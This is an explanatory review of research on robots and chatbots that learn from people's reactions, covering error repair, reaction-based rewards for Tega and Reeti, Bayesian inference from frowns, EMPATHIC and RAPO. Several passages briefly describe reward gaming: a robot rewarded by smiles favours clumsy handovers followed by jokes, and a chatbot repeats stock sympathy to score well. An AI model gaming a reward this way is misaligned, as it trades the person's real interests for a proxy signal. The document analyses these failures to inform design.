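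Song and colleagues blurred the faces in the public version of the recordings, then retrained π0.5 on the blurred video to check that it was still useful. On each of six tasks, the new policy did as well as the original or succeeded in one more trial out of 20. Posture and arm movements were apparently enough for these tasks. But the tasks involved reaching, pointing and handing things over, and none required the robot to notice that someone looked worried, so the result does not show that a robot could do without faces when a frown is the only sign of trouble.

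The learned responses carried over only partly to new people. With two people whose build differed from the usual partner's, average success fell from 76% to 64%. Most of the extra failures were ordinary handling errors, but the robot also followed gestures less reliably in the pointing tasks.

### Repairing a mistake

Sometimes a reaction suggests that the robot has already done something wrong. The robot can then stop, ask what is the matter, apologise, explain or try again. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, combined several of these in a robot arm that helped people build a bench and pack boxes. The arm works as follows:

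1. One program looks for facial movements that resemble reactions to errors, and a language model looks for remarks that suggest one.
2. If more than half of a four-second window of facial data looks like a reaction, or someone makes such a remark, the program checks whether the arm is moving or has moved in the last three seconds. If not, it ignores the signal.
3. The arm pauses and asks a yes-or-no question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"
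4. If the person confirms a problem, the robot apologises and carries out a recovery that the researchers programmed in advance. If there is no problem, the program temporarily requires stronger facial evidence before it asks again.

The question in step 3 makes false alarms less harmful, so the robot can act on weaker evidence than it would need to correct itself without checking. Raising the threshold after a false alarm is a short-term adjustment and not learning, since the threshold gradually returns to its original value.

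Fourteen people used this robot, and another fourteen used one that relied entirely on people reporting its mistakes. In the bench task, the robot that read reactions detected errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other. Reactions triggered 38.5% of its detections, and people reported the remaining errors themselves. These reports also came sooner than those from people using the other robot, perhaps because the reaction-reading robot's questions had made people more willing to speak up. In the packing task, detection through reactions was no faster than people's own reports.

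Participants were more satisfied with how the questioning robot handled errors (a median of 6.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for the other robot), and they took even its mistaken questions well. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and had not planned to report it, but did so when asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it was wrong, and was relieved when it found out. Both robots apologised and used the same recoveries, so the difference in ratings supports noticing and asking but does not show whether the apology helped. In interviews, nine participants wanted the robot to take less initiative when the stakes were high, the recovery was complicated or the task naturally involved the user. Some suggested that in those cases it should ask for help or explain itself, and go through its plan for fixing the problem.

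Retrying is harder when the robot does not know what went wrong. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers of a robot waiter a tablet with a single button, which told the robot only that something had failed. A language model then used the customer's order and a list of what the robot had done so far to work out the likely mistake and make a new plan. If the robot had just picked up a drink when someone pressed the button, for example, the model could conclude that it was the wrong drink and send the robot to look again.

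The waiter completed 21 of 38 orders (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. People pressed the button in only eight of the 50 tasks, and the waiter went on to complete all eight. Without those eight, the second group would still have had 35 successes (70%), so the button directly accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest may be due to chance or to differences between the two groups, which were made up of different people. Some people did not notice a failure, or noticed it and did nothing. A robot that could also read reactions might catch some of the failures that people notice but do not report.

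The average anxiety score was 2.2 out of 5 with the button and 3.1 without it. Terashima and colleagues suggest that just having a way to correct the robot reassured people, since most never used it. But the robot also made fewer mistakes in the group with the button, which could also explain the lower anxiety.

People seem to want a robot to talk about its mistakes. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) asked 41 people, 12 of them healthcare workers, to find items in a hospital emergency trolley that gave directions by voice and lights. A hidden operator made the trolley give vague instructions, respond late, point to the wrong drawer or fail to understand a request. The participants later watched recordings of themselves and chose how they would have liked the trolley to respond. They strongly preferred spoken responses, especially an acknowledgement of the problem with guidance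 on what to do next, and rarely chose lights or other wordless signals. The preferred response also depended on the type of failure. These are stated preferences, and people might feel differently if they had to listen to an apology during a real emergency.

As the robot kept failing, the participants became less confused and more frustrated. An explanation may therefore help most after the first failure, and by the third people may just want the robot to get it right or let them take over.

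Some people take over without being asked. In the hallway study, Stiber and colleagues found that people physically helped the coffee robot after 44% of its errors, for example by grabbing a cup for it. The robot could not recognise this help, and some of it caused new errors. Before a robot tries again, it needs to check whether someone has already fixed the problem or is still reaching in to fix it.

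## Treating a reaction as the reward

An engineer can make a robot learn from a flinch, rather than just slow down for it, by turning people's reactions into a score and training the robot to increase that score. The score is then all or part of the robot's reward.

A person's reaction can often be only part of the reward. A robot arm that loses points when someone flinches but gains none for delivering a cup scores highest by never moving. Engineers who want the cup delivered have to reward delivery too, and decide how many flinches one delivery is worth.

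For some robots, people's reactions are almost the only thing to reward. A joke works if it amuses the listener, and a robot can't tell whether it did by observing the objects in the room. Much the same is true of a robot meant to keep someone company or put them at ease. This is the best argument for using reactions as the reward, and *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) adds two more. People find different things funny, so an engineer can't pick the best jokes in advance, and asking for a rating after every joke would interrupt the conversation. A camera and a microphone can detect smiles and laughter without interrupting, although people also smile and laugh to be polite.

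### Turning a face into a number

A typical formula comes from Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills* (2016). Their robot, Tega, is furry and about the size of a teddy bear, and it helped preschool children learn Spanish words in a tablet game. A phone beside it ran Affdex, commercial software that estimates two quantities from a face. Valence (v) is how positive or negative the expression looks, from −100 to 100, and engagement (e) runs from 0 to 100. The reward was

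r = 0.4 × (v + 100)/2 + 0.6 × e

The first term converts valence to the same 0–100 range as engagement. A mildly cheerful child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 50 gives a reward of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54. A displeased child with a valence of −40 and an engagement of 80 gives 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60. With these weights, which are set before the robot meets any children, the robot gets a higher reward from a displeased child who is highly engaged than from a cheerful one who is less engaged.

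A fixed formula also assumes that the engineer knows which expressions show that the robot is doing well. In the taxi game, Cui and colleagues avoided this assumption by training a reaction mapping, a model that estimates reward, error or preference from recorded reactions. Smiles were a poor guide to how the taxi was doing, but they are probably a better guide to whether a joke was funny.

### Choosing between two jokes

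The simplest learning method treats every choice as separate from the last. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. The robot keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each action a, and updates it after each try:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here r is the reward it has just measured. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards r.

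Suppose a robot can tell puns or riddles and measures laughter from 0 to 1. Both estimates start at 0.5, and α is 0.2.

1. A pun gets 0.9, so its estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58.
2. A riddle gets 0.3, so its estimate falls to 0.46.
3. The robot tells another pun, because puns have the higher estimate. It gets 0.2, and the estimate falls to 0.504.
4. Puns are still ahead, so it tells a third. This also gets 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.443, and the robot now prefers riddles.

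If the robot always chose the kind of joke with the higher estimate, one riddle that happened to get a poor reaction could stop it from telling riddles for a long time. Many programs therefore choose at random with a small probability ε. With two kinds of joke and ε = 0.1, the robot tells the kind with the lower estimate 5% of the time.

The update assumes that the laughter was caused by the robot's most recent joke. If the listener takes a moment to get the first pun, they may not laugh until the riddle has begun. The pun then gets 0.3 and the riddle 0.9, so the two estimates swap and the robot prefers riddles, even though the listener was laughing at the pun.

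A bandit method also ignores what a joke does to the listener's mood. Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, and takes account of what the next state makes possible:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, s′. Suppose the estimate for telling a pun to a bored listener is 0.4, and α and γ are both 0.5. The pun gets a laugh of only 0.3, but the listener cheers up, and the best joke for a cheerful listener has an estimate of 0.8. The estimate for the pun moves halfway from 0.4 towards 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, to 0.55. It rises even though the laugh was weaker than expected, because the pun made the next joke more likely to succeed. Tega's Spanish game used SARSA, a variant that uses the action the robot actually takes next instead of the best one.

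### Distance and gaze

An early robot of this kind was Robovie II, a humanoid. Mitsunaga and colleagues programmed it to read small body signals of comfort and discomfort, and to adjust how far away it stood, how it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so the robot had no short list of actions to keep estimates for. It used a policy gradient method, which adjusts the settings directly:

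θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

θ stands for the settings, J(θ) for the expected reward under them, and ∇J(θ) for the direction in which the reward rises fastest. Suppose a robot normally stands 1 metre away. It tries 0.9 metres and gets an average reward of 0.5, then tries 1.1 metres and gets 0.7. The reward is rising by 1 per metre, so with α = 0.05 the robot moves its usual distance out to 1.05 metres and tests again from there.

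Robovie II adapted to individual preferences in a pilot study with twelve people, too few to show how often the method would fail. Raggioli, D'Asaro and Rossi (2023) later applied reinforcement learning, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Approaching Behavior*, to a robot that monitors people and should approach them without causing discomfort or getting in their way.

### Tega and the Spanish words

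In the Spanish game, Tega chose among seven behaviors whenever a child finished a task or ran out of time. Six combined a mood with a level of energy, from an excited "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!" to a yawn and "I'm tired", and the seventh was to do nothing. The state combined the child's valence and engagement, whether the child had just touched the tablet, and whether the last answer was right, giving 24 possibilities. At first, the robot mostly mirrored the child's mood. It then learned from the reward with some children and kept the starting rule with the others.

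Gordon and colleagues recruited 34 children aged three to five and ran the study in their classrooms over two months. They excluded children who completed fewer than three sessions, and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's instructions, which left nine children in each group. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points on a 200-point scale with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other. These changes differed significantly, but the two groups' valence did not differ significantly in either the first session or the last. With so few children, this is weak evidence that the robot's learning made them happier. Gordon and colleagues found that children learned some of the Spanish words, but did not report whether the learning robot taught them more.

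The team also compared children's faces in the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's gestures. Valence rose after a nod or an interested lean forward, and dropped sharply after a sad display. Engagement changed significantly only after a yawn, when it fell. Engagement had the larger weight in the reward but hardly responded to the robot's gestures, so much of its variation was probably noise for learning.

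The robot never observed a child in a sustained negative mood, so it could not learn how to respond to one. A robot that learns only from its own experience learns least about the states it rarely encounters, and an unhappy child may be the one who most needs it to respond well.

### Reeti's jokes

Weber and colleagues used Reeti, a robot that can pull faces as well as talk. They gave it 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds. It learned which kind of act a listener liked, including combinations such as a joke with a grimace, and then picked at random within that kind to avoid repeating the same joke. The reward was the average of a smile score and a laughter score, measured from the punchline to the end of the act. The two scores also served as the state, so the robot could learn to respond differently to a listener who was already laughing.

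Twenty-four students each heard two sets of 25 acts, one from the learning robot and one from a version that chose at random. Half heard the learning robot first. Across both sets, learning made no clear difference to how much people smiled and laughed. In the first set, the 12 people with the learning robot smiled and laughed significantly more than the 12 with the random one. In the second set, the random robot seemed to do better.

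Weber and colleagues attribute this to first impressions, suggesting that people who met the better robot first stayed amused and people who met the worse one first never warmed to it. But the 12 people who started with the learning robot may have smiled and laughed more readily than the other 12, which would also explain why they scored higher with both robots. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but such ratings are weak evidence of how readily people smile or laugh. Comparing each person's two sets avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no benefit.

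People sometimes rated the random robot as funnier, possibly because it varied its acts more. The learning robot kept repeating whatever had worked. Its reward scored each act separately and gave no credit for surprise, so the robot gained little by saving a grimace for later.

### Tega and the storybooks

*A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments. Tega told picture-book stories to children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English, asked them questions along the way, and then invited them to retell the story. It learned how difficult each child's stories should be. Every sentence counted as an action, classified by whether it contained a word the child might not know and whether its grammar was easier than, similar to or harder than the child's own.

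Half of the reward came from engagement and half from learning:

r = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

To score engagement, the program divided the range of facial activity in each child's first session into quarters, numbered n = 1 to 4. Each child had separate quarters because some children's faces move much more than others'. The engagement score was 25n if the child answered the robot's question and 25(n − 5) if not. The learning score was −100 if nothing in the retelling matched the sentence. A matching phrase scored 0 if it was easy and familiar, 50 if it had either a new word or grammar at or above the child's level, and 100 if it had both.

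A lively child (n = 4) who answers the question but repeats nothing from the story gives a reward of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, so the robot cannot get much reward just by being entertaining. The engagement half of the reward was there to stop the robot from always choosing the hardest book.

The study ran for three months in 12 classrooms. Twenty-two children had the learning robot, 22 had one that followed a fixed curriculum, and 23 had no robot. All took a four-choice test on rare words that the researchers had put into the stories, such as "donned" for "put on". Before the sessions, every group scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Afterwards, the children with the learning robot got 49% right, compared with 39% for the fixed curriculum and 25% for no robot. Children with the learning robot also leaned forward more and had higher skin conductance, which tends to rise with engagement.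 But their skin conductance was already higher during the robot's opening greeting, so the stories may not explain all of the difference.

This is the best result for the approach, but it doesn't show how much the children's facial expressions contributed. Unlike the fixed curriculum, the learning robot also tracked each child's vocabulary and grammar. A robot that adapted to the retellings and ignored facial expressions might have taught just as many words.

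It is also unclear how much the robot learned about individual children. Park and colleagues point out that its policies came to differ from child to child. On average, two children's policies had the same best action in a given state 21% of the time. With six possible actions, random estimates would match about 17% of the time, so noise could have produced much of this variation.

### How the field divides

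Many robots that learn from people's feedback don't read reactions like these. Akalin and Loutfi sort the studies in their survey by learning method, reward channel and what the reward measures. Q-learning and its variants are the most common methods. The channels include buttons, touch, speech, facial expressions and estimates of attention or engagement. Much of the feedback is explicit. For example, one team taught a robot dog by stroking it for good behaviour and tapping it for bad. Another built a joke-telling robot much like Reeti, but had listeners rate each joke "very funny", "funny", "indifferent" or "not funny".

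Designers can score the level of a reaction or the change in it. Leite and colleagues built a chess companion for children that scored each supportive remark by the change in the probability that the child was in a good mood. If the probability went from 0.3 to 0.7, the reward was 0.4. This helps with children whose faces are naturally still, but a remark that keeps a cheerful child's probability at 0.9 gets no reward.

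Some rewards cover both the task and the person's response. One team gave a robot bartender a large reward for serving a customer and subtracted penalties for making people wait or for turning away while someone was still talking. These penalties depend on rules about polite behaviour, so the robot can lose points even if the customer does not seem to mind.

### Few reactions, and fading ones

Physical Intelligence's laundry robot could fold a T-shirt 600 times in one round of practice. Reeti had 25 acts to learn someone's sense of humour. Suppose one kind of joke really earns 0.1 more than another, and single reactions vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3. After n jokes of each kind, the standard error of the measured difference is

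0.3 × √(2/n)

To bring this down to 0.05, half the true difference, the robot needs to tell 72 jokes of each kind, or 144 in total. At Reeti's pace of 25 acts in 10 to 15 minutes, comparing just two kinds of joke would take roughly an hour to an hour and a half.

More detailed states make the shortage worse. The storytelling Tega had 20 states and six actions, so it needed 120 estimates for each child. It collected about 423 observations per child, fewer than four per estimate, and its policy had not settled by the end of the study. The policy in the Spanish game had not settled after seven sessions either.

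Badly timed reactions waste some of these few observations. Weber and colleagues noticed that some listeners laughed before the measuring window opened or after it closed, sometimes during the next act. They expected later observations to correct these errors, which is reasonable if there are enough of them. Akalin and Loutfi describe a more careful method by Tseng and colleagues, who modelled how long people take to respond and used this to match feedback to the robot's earlier actions. This helped their service robot collect more reward when feedback came late.

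The robot becomes less new to a person while it collects more of their reactions. Candon found that players' faces moved less when a robot repeated much the same behaviour. If a person laughs less at everything over time, the joke the robot told last will look worse than one it has not tried for a while. The robot may then switch back and forth between jokes in response to a decline that has nothing to do with which joke it chose.

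Lowering the learning rate makes the robot steadier, but it also means later reactions do less to correct estimates formed when the robot was a novelty. Gordon and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.5 in the first session to 0.1 by the fifth. Park and colleagues kept theirs at or above 0.125 so the estimates could keep changing.

### Crowds and simulated people

Two ways around the shortage are to pool judgements from many people or to simulate the people. Recent work has tried both.

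*Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach with the humanoid robot Pepper. A large language model wrote code for arm and head movements to go with 50 everyday phrases, such as greetings and apologies. The researchers filmed Pepper performing them, and 50 people online rated the videos for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. Each gesture got 20 sets of ratings. The researchers then trained the language model to produce movements more like the higher-rated ones. They repeated the process with new viewers, for a total of five rounds and 250 people. The gestures became more expressive, relevant and fluid.

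Averaging 20 opinions removes much of the noise a robot faces when it learns from one listener. But these are explicit ratings from people watching a video, not reactions from someone Pepper was talking to. The resulting gesture also suits the average viewer, whereas Reeti and Tega were meant to adapt to one person.

Researchers working on text chatbots have gone further with simulation. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a language model to be more empathetic by using emotion scores as the reward. In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train one on the reactions themselves, with a method called Reaction Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO). During training, another language model played the user in place of a live person.

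Ye and colleagues wanted to improve on training that scores a chatbot's replies against experts' criteria. A model can do well on those by repeating "I'm sorry to hear that" while the user feels that nobody is listening. RAPO scores what happens next instead:

J = E[F(x, a, u)]

Here x is the conversation so far, a is the model's reply, u is the user's reaction to it, and F rates the outcome. E is the average over the replies the model might give and the reactions they might get. Training works like this:

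1. A language model goes through recorded support conversations and keeps only the turns where the reply made a difference to the user's mood or to the direction of the conversation.
2. For each of these turns, the model in training writes several alternative replies.
3. The simulated user, who has a set personality and emotional state, reacts to each one.
4. A reward model compares all the replies and reactions together. It ranks them, gives each a score, and writes a criticism explaining the reaction.
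5. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 8, 6 and 4 become about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training makes replies with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.
6. For the worst reply, the model also sees the user's reaction and the criticism, and works out how it would have worded the reply with that knowledge. It then learns to make the same word choices without the hint.

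The last step uses information that is lost when a reaction is reduced to a reward number. A simulated user who says "I just want to be confirmed" has explained what was wrong with the reply, much as the coffee robot's user did by doubting that it could brew without a capsule. Reeti and Tega learned only from numbers, so they could not use such a remark.

The measured benefit of the reactions is small. On EmoHarbor, a test that also simulates the user, one model scored 2.10 out of 5 before training and 2.27 after RAPO. When Ye and colleagues replaced the reactions with experts' criteria and kept the written criticism, the model scored 2.18. That version was slightly better at improving the user's mood (1.28 against 1.26), even though learning from reactions was supposed to help with this. In 50 simulated support conversations, human judges preferred the version trained on reactions in 46%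 of cases and the other in 32%. With so few conversations, that gap could easily be chance.

Simulation can supply as many reactions as computing time allows, but their quality depends on the simulated user. Ye and colleagues used one simulator for emotional support and another for social role-play, and did not test how much the results depended on the choice of simulator. A robot trained this way would need a simulator that could also predict when people laugh, flinch or look away. Akalin and Loutfi identify modelling human behaviour as one of the main difficulties in training social robots in simulation.

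## Treating a reaction as evidence of what the person wants

Laughter was part of Reeti's reward, so Reeti learned to get more of it. A robot can instead treat a laugh or a frown as a clue to what the person wants it to do, which it cannot observe directly. This approach assumes that the person has a hidden reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each thing the robot might do. The robot tries to collect as much of that reward as possible, but can infer the values only from the person's behaviour.

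The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), one common approach keeps a probability for each possible reward function and updates the probabilities as a user ranks the robot's movements. Researchers have used it to steer simulated cars and to help people with assembly work. Rankings are explicit feedback. The same calculation applies to a frown, but a frown is harder to use because people frown for many reasons.

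The two approaches can make a robot behave quite differently. Suppose the cup robot tells a joke after each clumsy handover, and people smile at the joke. If smiles are the reward, training favours the clumsy handover with a joke over a careful handover that gets no smile. A robot that treats smiles as evidence gains nothing from the joke, because it gets no credit for the smile itself. The smile also hardly changes its estimate of what people want, since they smile at jokes whether or not they minded the gripper.

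This protection depends on the robot's model of people. If people in that model smile only when a handover went well, the robot will conclude from a smile at the joke that its clumsy handovers are fine. It will be wrong about the person and keep making clumsy handovers, even though it still isn't trying to cause smiles.

### Updating on a frown

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about someone it has just met. Either they mind the gripper coming close to their hand or they don't, and at first both are equally likely. The robot hands over a cup at close range and the person frowns. People who mind frown after half of such handovers. People who don't mind frown after a fifth of them, perhaps because of a message on their phone. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that this person minds:

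P(minds | frown) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71

If the robot hands over a second cup the same way and the person frowns again, the same calculation raises the probability from 0.71 to 0.86. If the person doesn't frown the second time, the probability falls to 0.61, because someone who doesn't mind is more likely to not frown (0.8) than someone who minds (0.5).

The robot then uses these probabilities to choose an action. Suppose a close handover is worth 10 to someone who doesn't mind the closeness and 5 to someone who does, while a slower one at arm's length is worth 7 to either. Before any frown, the close handover is worth 7.5 on average, so the robot chooses it. After one frown, its average value falls to 10 − 5 × 0.71 ≈ 6.4, and the robot switches to the slower one. It can also use the same inference when handing over a plate or a pair of scissors, since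 the hypothesis is about the person rather than the cup.

Once the robot switches to keeping its distance, it stops seeing how the person reacts to close handovers, so a wrong conclusion drawn from one misleading frown can last. To correct it, the robot would have to risk another close handover.

### When the second frown adds less

The figure of 0.86 assumes that, among people who mind the gripper, those who frowned the first time are just as likely as the others to frown the second time, and that the same is true among people who don't mind.

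Real frowns often break this assumption. If the person read some bad news before the first handover and is still frowning at the second, the second frown was certain under both hypotheses. It adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 0.71. There are also cases in between. Suppose a first frown raises the chance of a second to 0.9 for people who mind and 0.8 for people who don't, because moods last. The probability after two frowns is then

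(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.61 ≈ 0.74,

which is barely more than after one.

A camera can make the error enormous. At 30 frames per second, a one-second frown appears in 30 frames. Each frown multiplies the odds that the person minds by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so a program that counted every frame as a new frown would multiply them by 2.5³⁰, or about 870 billion, and the robot would be practically certain that the person minds. An engineer can avoid this by counting the whole frown as one event. Allowing for a bad mood that lasts all afternoon is harder, because the robot has to estimate the mood as well.

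### Behaviour as a choice

The example took the probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 as given. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a general way to derive such probabilities for deliberate behaviour. They treat what a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person tends to choose options that lead to high reward. An engineer has to specify the options, which the person may never have consciously listed, and a "grounding" that translates each option into something the robot would do. The grounding is necessary because the reward function assigns values to the robot's movements, not to button presses or sentences.

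| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two movements | Prefer the other | The two movements |
| Demonstrates a movement | Demonstrate any other | That movement with all the others |
| Pushes the arm aside | Push it differently | The paths that would follow from each push |
| Switches the robot off | Let it carry on | Staying put with finishing the movement |
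| Praises or criticises | The opposite | What the robot did with what the person expected |

The probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the movement that c leads to, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best.

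Suppose someone switches off the cup robot as it approaches. Staying put is worth 0 to the person, and finishing the handover is worth −1 if they mind the gripper and 2 if they don't. With β = 1, someone who minds presses the switch with probability 0.73, and someone who doesn't presses it with probability 0.12. If the robot starts out considering both equally likely, the press raises its probability that the person minds from 0.5 to 0.86. With β = 0.1, the probabilities of pressing are 0.52 and 0.45, and the robot's estimate rises only to 0.54. The same press can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how rational the engineer assumes people to be.

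The last row of the table accounts for people's expectations of the robot, which a robot mistakenly ignores when it treats praise as a reward of +1. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments showing that people praise and criticise a robot relative to what they expected of it. Praise then means that the robot did better than expected, so a clumsy robot can get plenty of praise for a mediocre handover while a good robot may get none for an excellent one.

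A robot can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β, provided the signals are independent given the reward function. This is the same assumption that failed for the frowns. The robot can also use the model to decide what type of feedback to ask for. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative type at the start, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough idea of the reward. The type of feedback a person chooses is itself informative. For instance, someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged it probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

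The person may also act sensibly on a false belief, for example by stopping a safe movement that they expect to go badly. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that a program can sometimes still recover the reward function. It assumes that people comparing two unfinished movements consider both the reward so far and what they expect to happen next. In one example, two simulated people wanted the same thing but had different beliefs about their surroundings, and the method recovered their shared reward function from either one's choices. However, these were deliberate comparisons, and a robot would need many of them.

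The choice model fits a frown or a flinch much less well. People don't usually choose to flinch because of where it will lead, so it isn't clear what the other options are or how to ground them. Jeon and colleagues accept that their model will not fit every kind of feedback, and warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand. For involuntary reactions, the alternative is to measure how people react when their wishes are already known.

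### EMPATHIC

Cui and colleagues took this route in 2020 with EMPATHIC, the method behind the taxi game. By their account it was the first system to learn from people whom nobody had told to teach or react. They began by defining the problem, which they call learning from implicit human feedback. It extends the Markov decision process to a longer list:

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

S, A, T and γ are as before, and d₀ gives the probability of each starting state. Rᴴ is the person's reward function, which the robot cannot observe, though it has to maximise its return under Rᴴ. Xᴴ is the set of observations the robot can make of the person, such as a stretch of video. Ξ gives the probability of each observation, given what the robot has done and what the person wants. The 0.5 and 0.2 in the frown example are two values of Ξ.

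EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, researchers set up a situation in which they know what people want, record people's reactions, and train a reaction mapping from those reactions to the known rewards. In the second, someone watches a robot whose rewards are unknown, and the mapping estimates them. The mapping uses only the person's reactions, not the state of the task, so it can in principle be reused for a different task.

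The first stage works only if people care how the agent does. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. Each point was worth $1, so a passenger earned them $6, a roadblock cost them $1 and a parked car cost them $5. The researchers added or removed chips after every session, and participants exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card at the end. Before the sessions, participants practiced driving the taxi themselves so that they understood the game. They also chose which vehicle to lease. The choice affected only the vehicle's appearance but may have made them care more about it.

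The taxi drove around an eight-by-eight grid. To produce good and bad events, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It chose again after reaching each object. Sometimes it also switched on the way, because Cui and colleagues thought people would react more if it occasionally broke their expectations. The 17 participants were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20.

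The network received the 13 merged frames of facial and head measurements described earlier. It first compressed the facial numbers and the head numbers separately, then joined them and passed them through several more layers to get a probability for each reward. Training minimised a sum of three terms:

loss = −log p(correct reward) − 2 log p(correct sign) + gesture error

The second term penalises the network for confusing a gain with a loss, but not for confusing −1 with −5. The third rewards it for also predicting the nods, frowns and other gestures that the researchers had marked by hand. With so little data, this extra task made the network less likely to memorise individual faces.

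#### Ranking the rewards

For the first test, Cui and colleagues set aside one of each participant's three sessions. The program was given the three possible rewards but not which object carried which, so it had six hypotheses. It began by treating them as equally likely, then updated their probabilities using the network's output for each event.

Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network estimates from the person's face a probability of 0.2 for +6, 0.5 for −1 and 0.3 for −5. The program multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the reward that hypothesis assigns to roadblocks. After rescaling, the two hypotheses that assign −1 have a probability of 0.25 each, the two that assign −5 have 0.15 each, and the two that assign +6 have 0.10 each. These become the starting probabilities for the next event. This method treats events as independent, although two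 events in quick succession can share some of the same facial data.

The program ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.002, or p = 0.02 without the hand-marked gestures). It generally did badly on participants whose faces the researchers had also found hard to read, which suggests that some people's faces contained little information about the taxi.

Cui and colleagues also started the program with a strong bias, and in four of six cases it still found the right ranking after enough events. The hardest bias to correct was a 90% starting probability on the ranking that put passengers first but swapped roadblocks and parked cars. People's reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked similar, so their faces gave little evidence against that ranking.

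#### Learning live

In the second test, ten new people each watched one session in which the taxi updated its probabilities as it drove and followed a near-optimal plan for whichever reward function was currently most likely. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than a taxi moving at random would have. In seven, the program ended up favouring a reward function that puts passengers first, which leads to the best driving. Two of the six hypotheses do this, so guessing would have succeeded about a third of the time.

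Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers tested friends in their homes, without paying them or giving them a practice drive. Cui and colleagues suspect that this made the results worse, because the friends had no stake in the taxi's earnings. But friends of the researchers might also have been unusually keen to see the taxi succeed. The result is encouraging for a pilot with ten people, and this was the only one of the three tests in which reactions changed what the agent did.

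#### From taxis to cans

The third test used the robot arm that sorted recycling. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of the eight attempts that the researchers had programmed in advance. Putting an aluminium can in the bin earned $2, putting anything else there cost $1, and leaving the bin empty earned nothing. The network had trained only on reactions to the taxi, and for this test it only rated how positive each moment looked.

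Cui and colleagues averaged these scores over each attempt, then over all the viewers, and used the results to rank the eight attempts. The ranking correlated with the true earnings (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is good evidence that reactions to one task can help evaluate another, but it relies on pooling fourteen viewers' reactions, and a robot in someone's kitchen has only one or two people to watch. The network had also been trained on the same viewers' reactions to the taxi game, so the test shows transfer to a new task but not to new people.

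#### What the method assumes

Six hypotheses is very few. A household robot would not know in advance that exactly three things matter to a person, or how much each is worth. The taxi's decisions also had few long-term consequences. If a robot does something now that will cause trouble in ten minutes, a person's face may show no reaction yet.

The network learned only from moments when the taxi reached an object. Cui and colleagues also tried to train networks to predict from faces whether each move was good, and how much better or worse it was than the alternatives. These networks began to memorise the training data before they learned anything useful. One likely reason is that a face hardly changes from one moment to the next, while the quality of the taxi's moves can change completely.

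The participants only watched, and Cui and colleagues say the natural next step is to study people who are busy with their own tasks. The researchers also did not account for changing expectations. Someone who has seen the taxi hit five parked cars may no longer react to the sixth, although the penalty is the same. People who know how such a system works might also fake reactions to steer it.

### Faces in place of key presses

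Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, worked with far more people, but asked them to teach. They used TAMER, in which a program learns to predict how a trainer will judge each action:

R̂(s, a) = w · Φ(s, a)

Φ(s, a) describes the situation and the action as a list of numbers, and w is the list of weights the program learns from the trainer's key presses. The agent takes the action it predicts the trainer will judge most highly. Like EMPATHIC, TAMER estimates a function inside the trainer's head, but it models what the trainer will press rather than the goal behind it.

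At a science museum in Amsterdam, Li and colleagues gave 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 up to 15 minutes each to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario, and analyzed data from 498 of them. They told about half that their facial expressions would train the agent along with their key presses, but only the key presses trained the agents. Separately, about half saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of the family or friends training alongside them.

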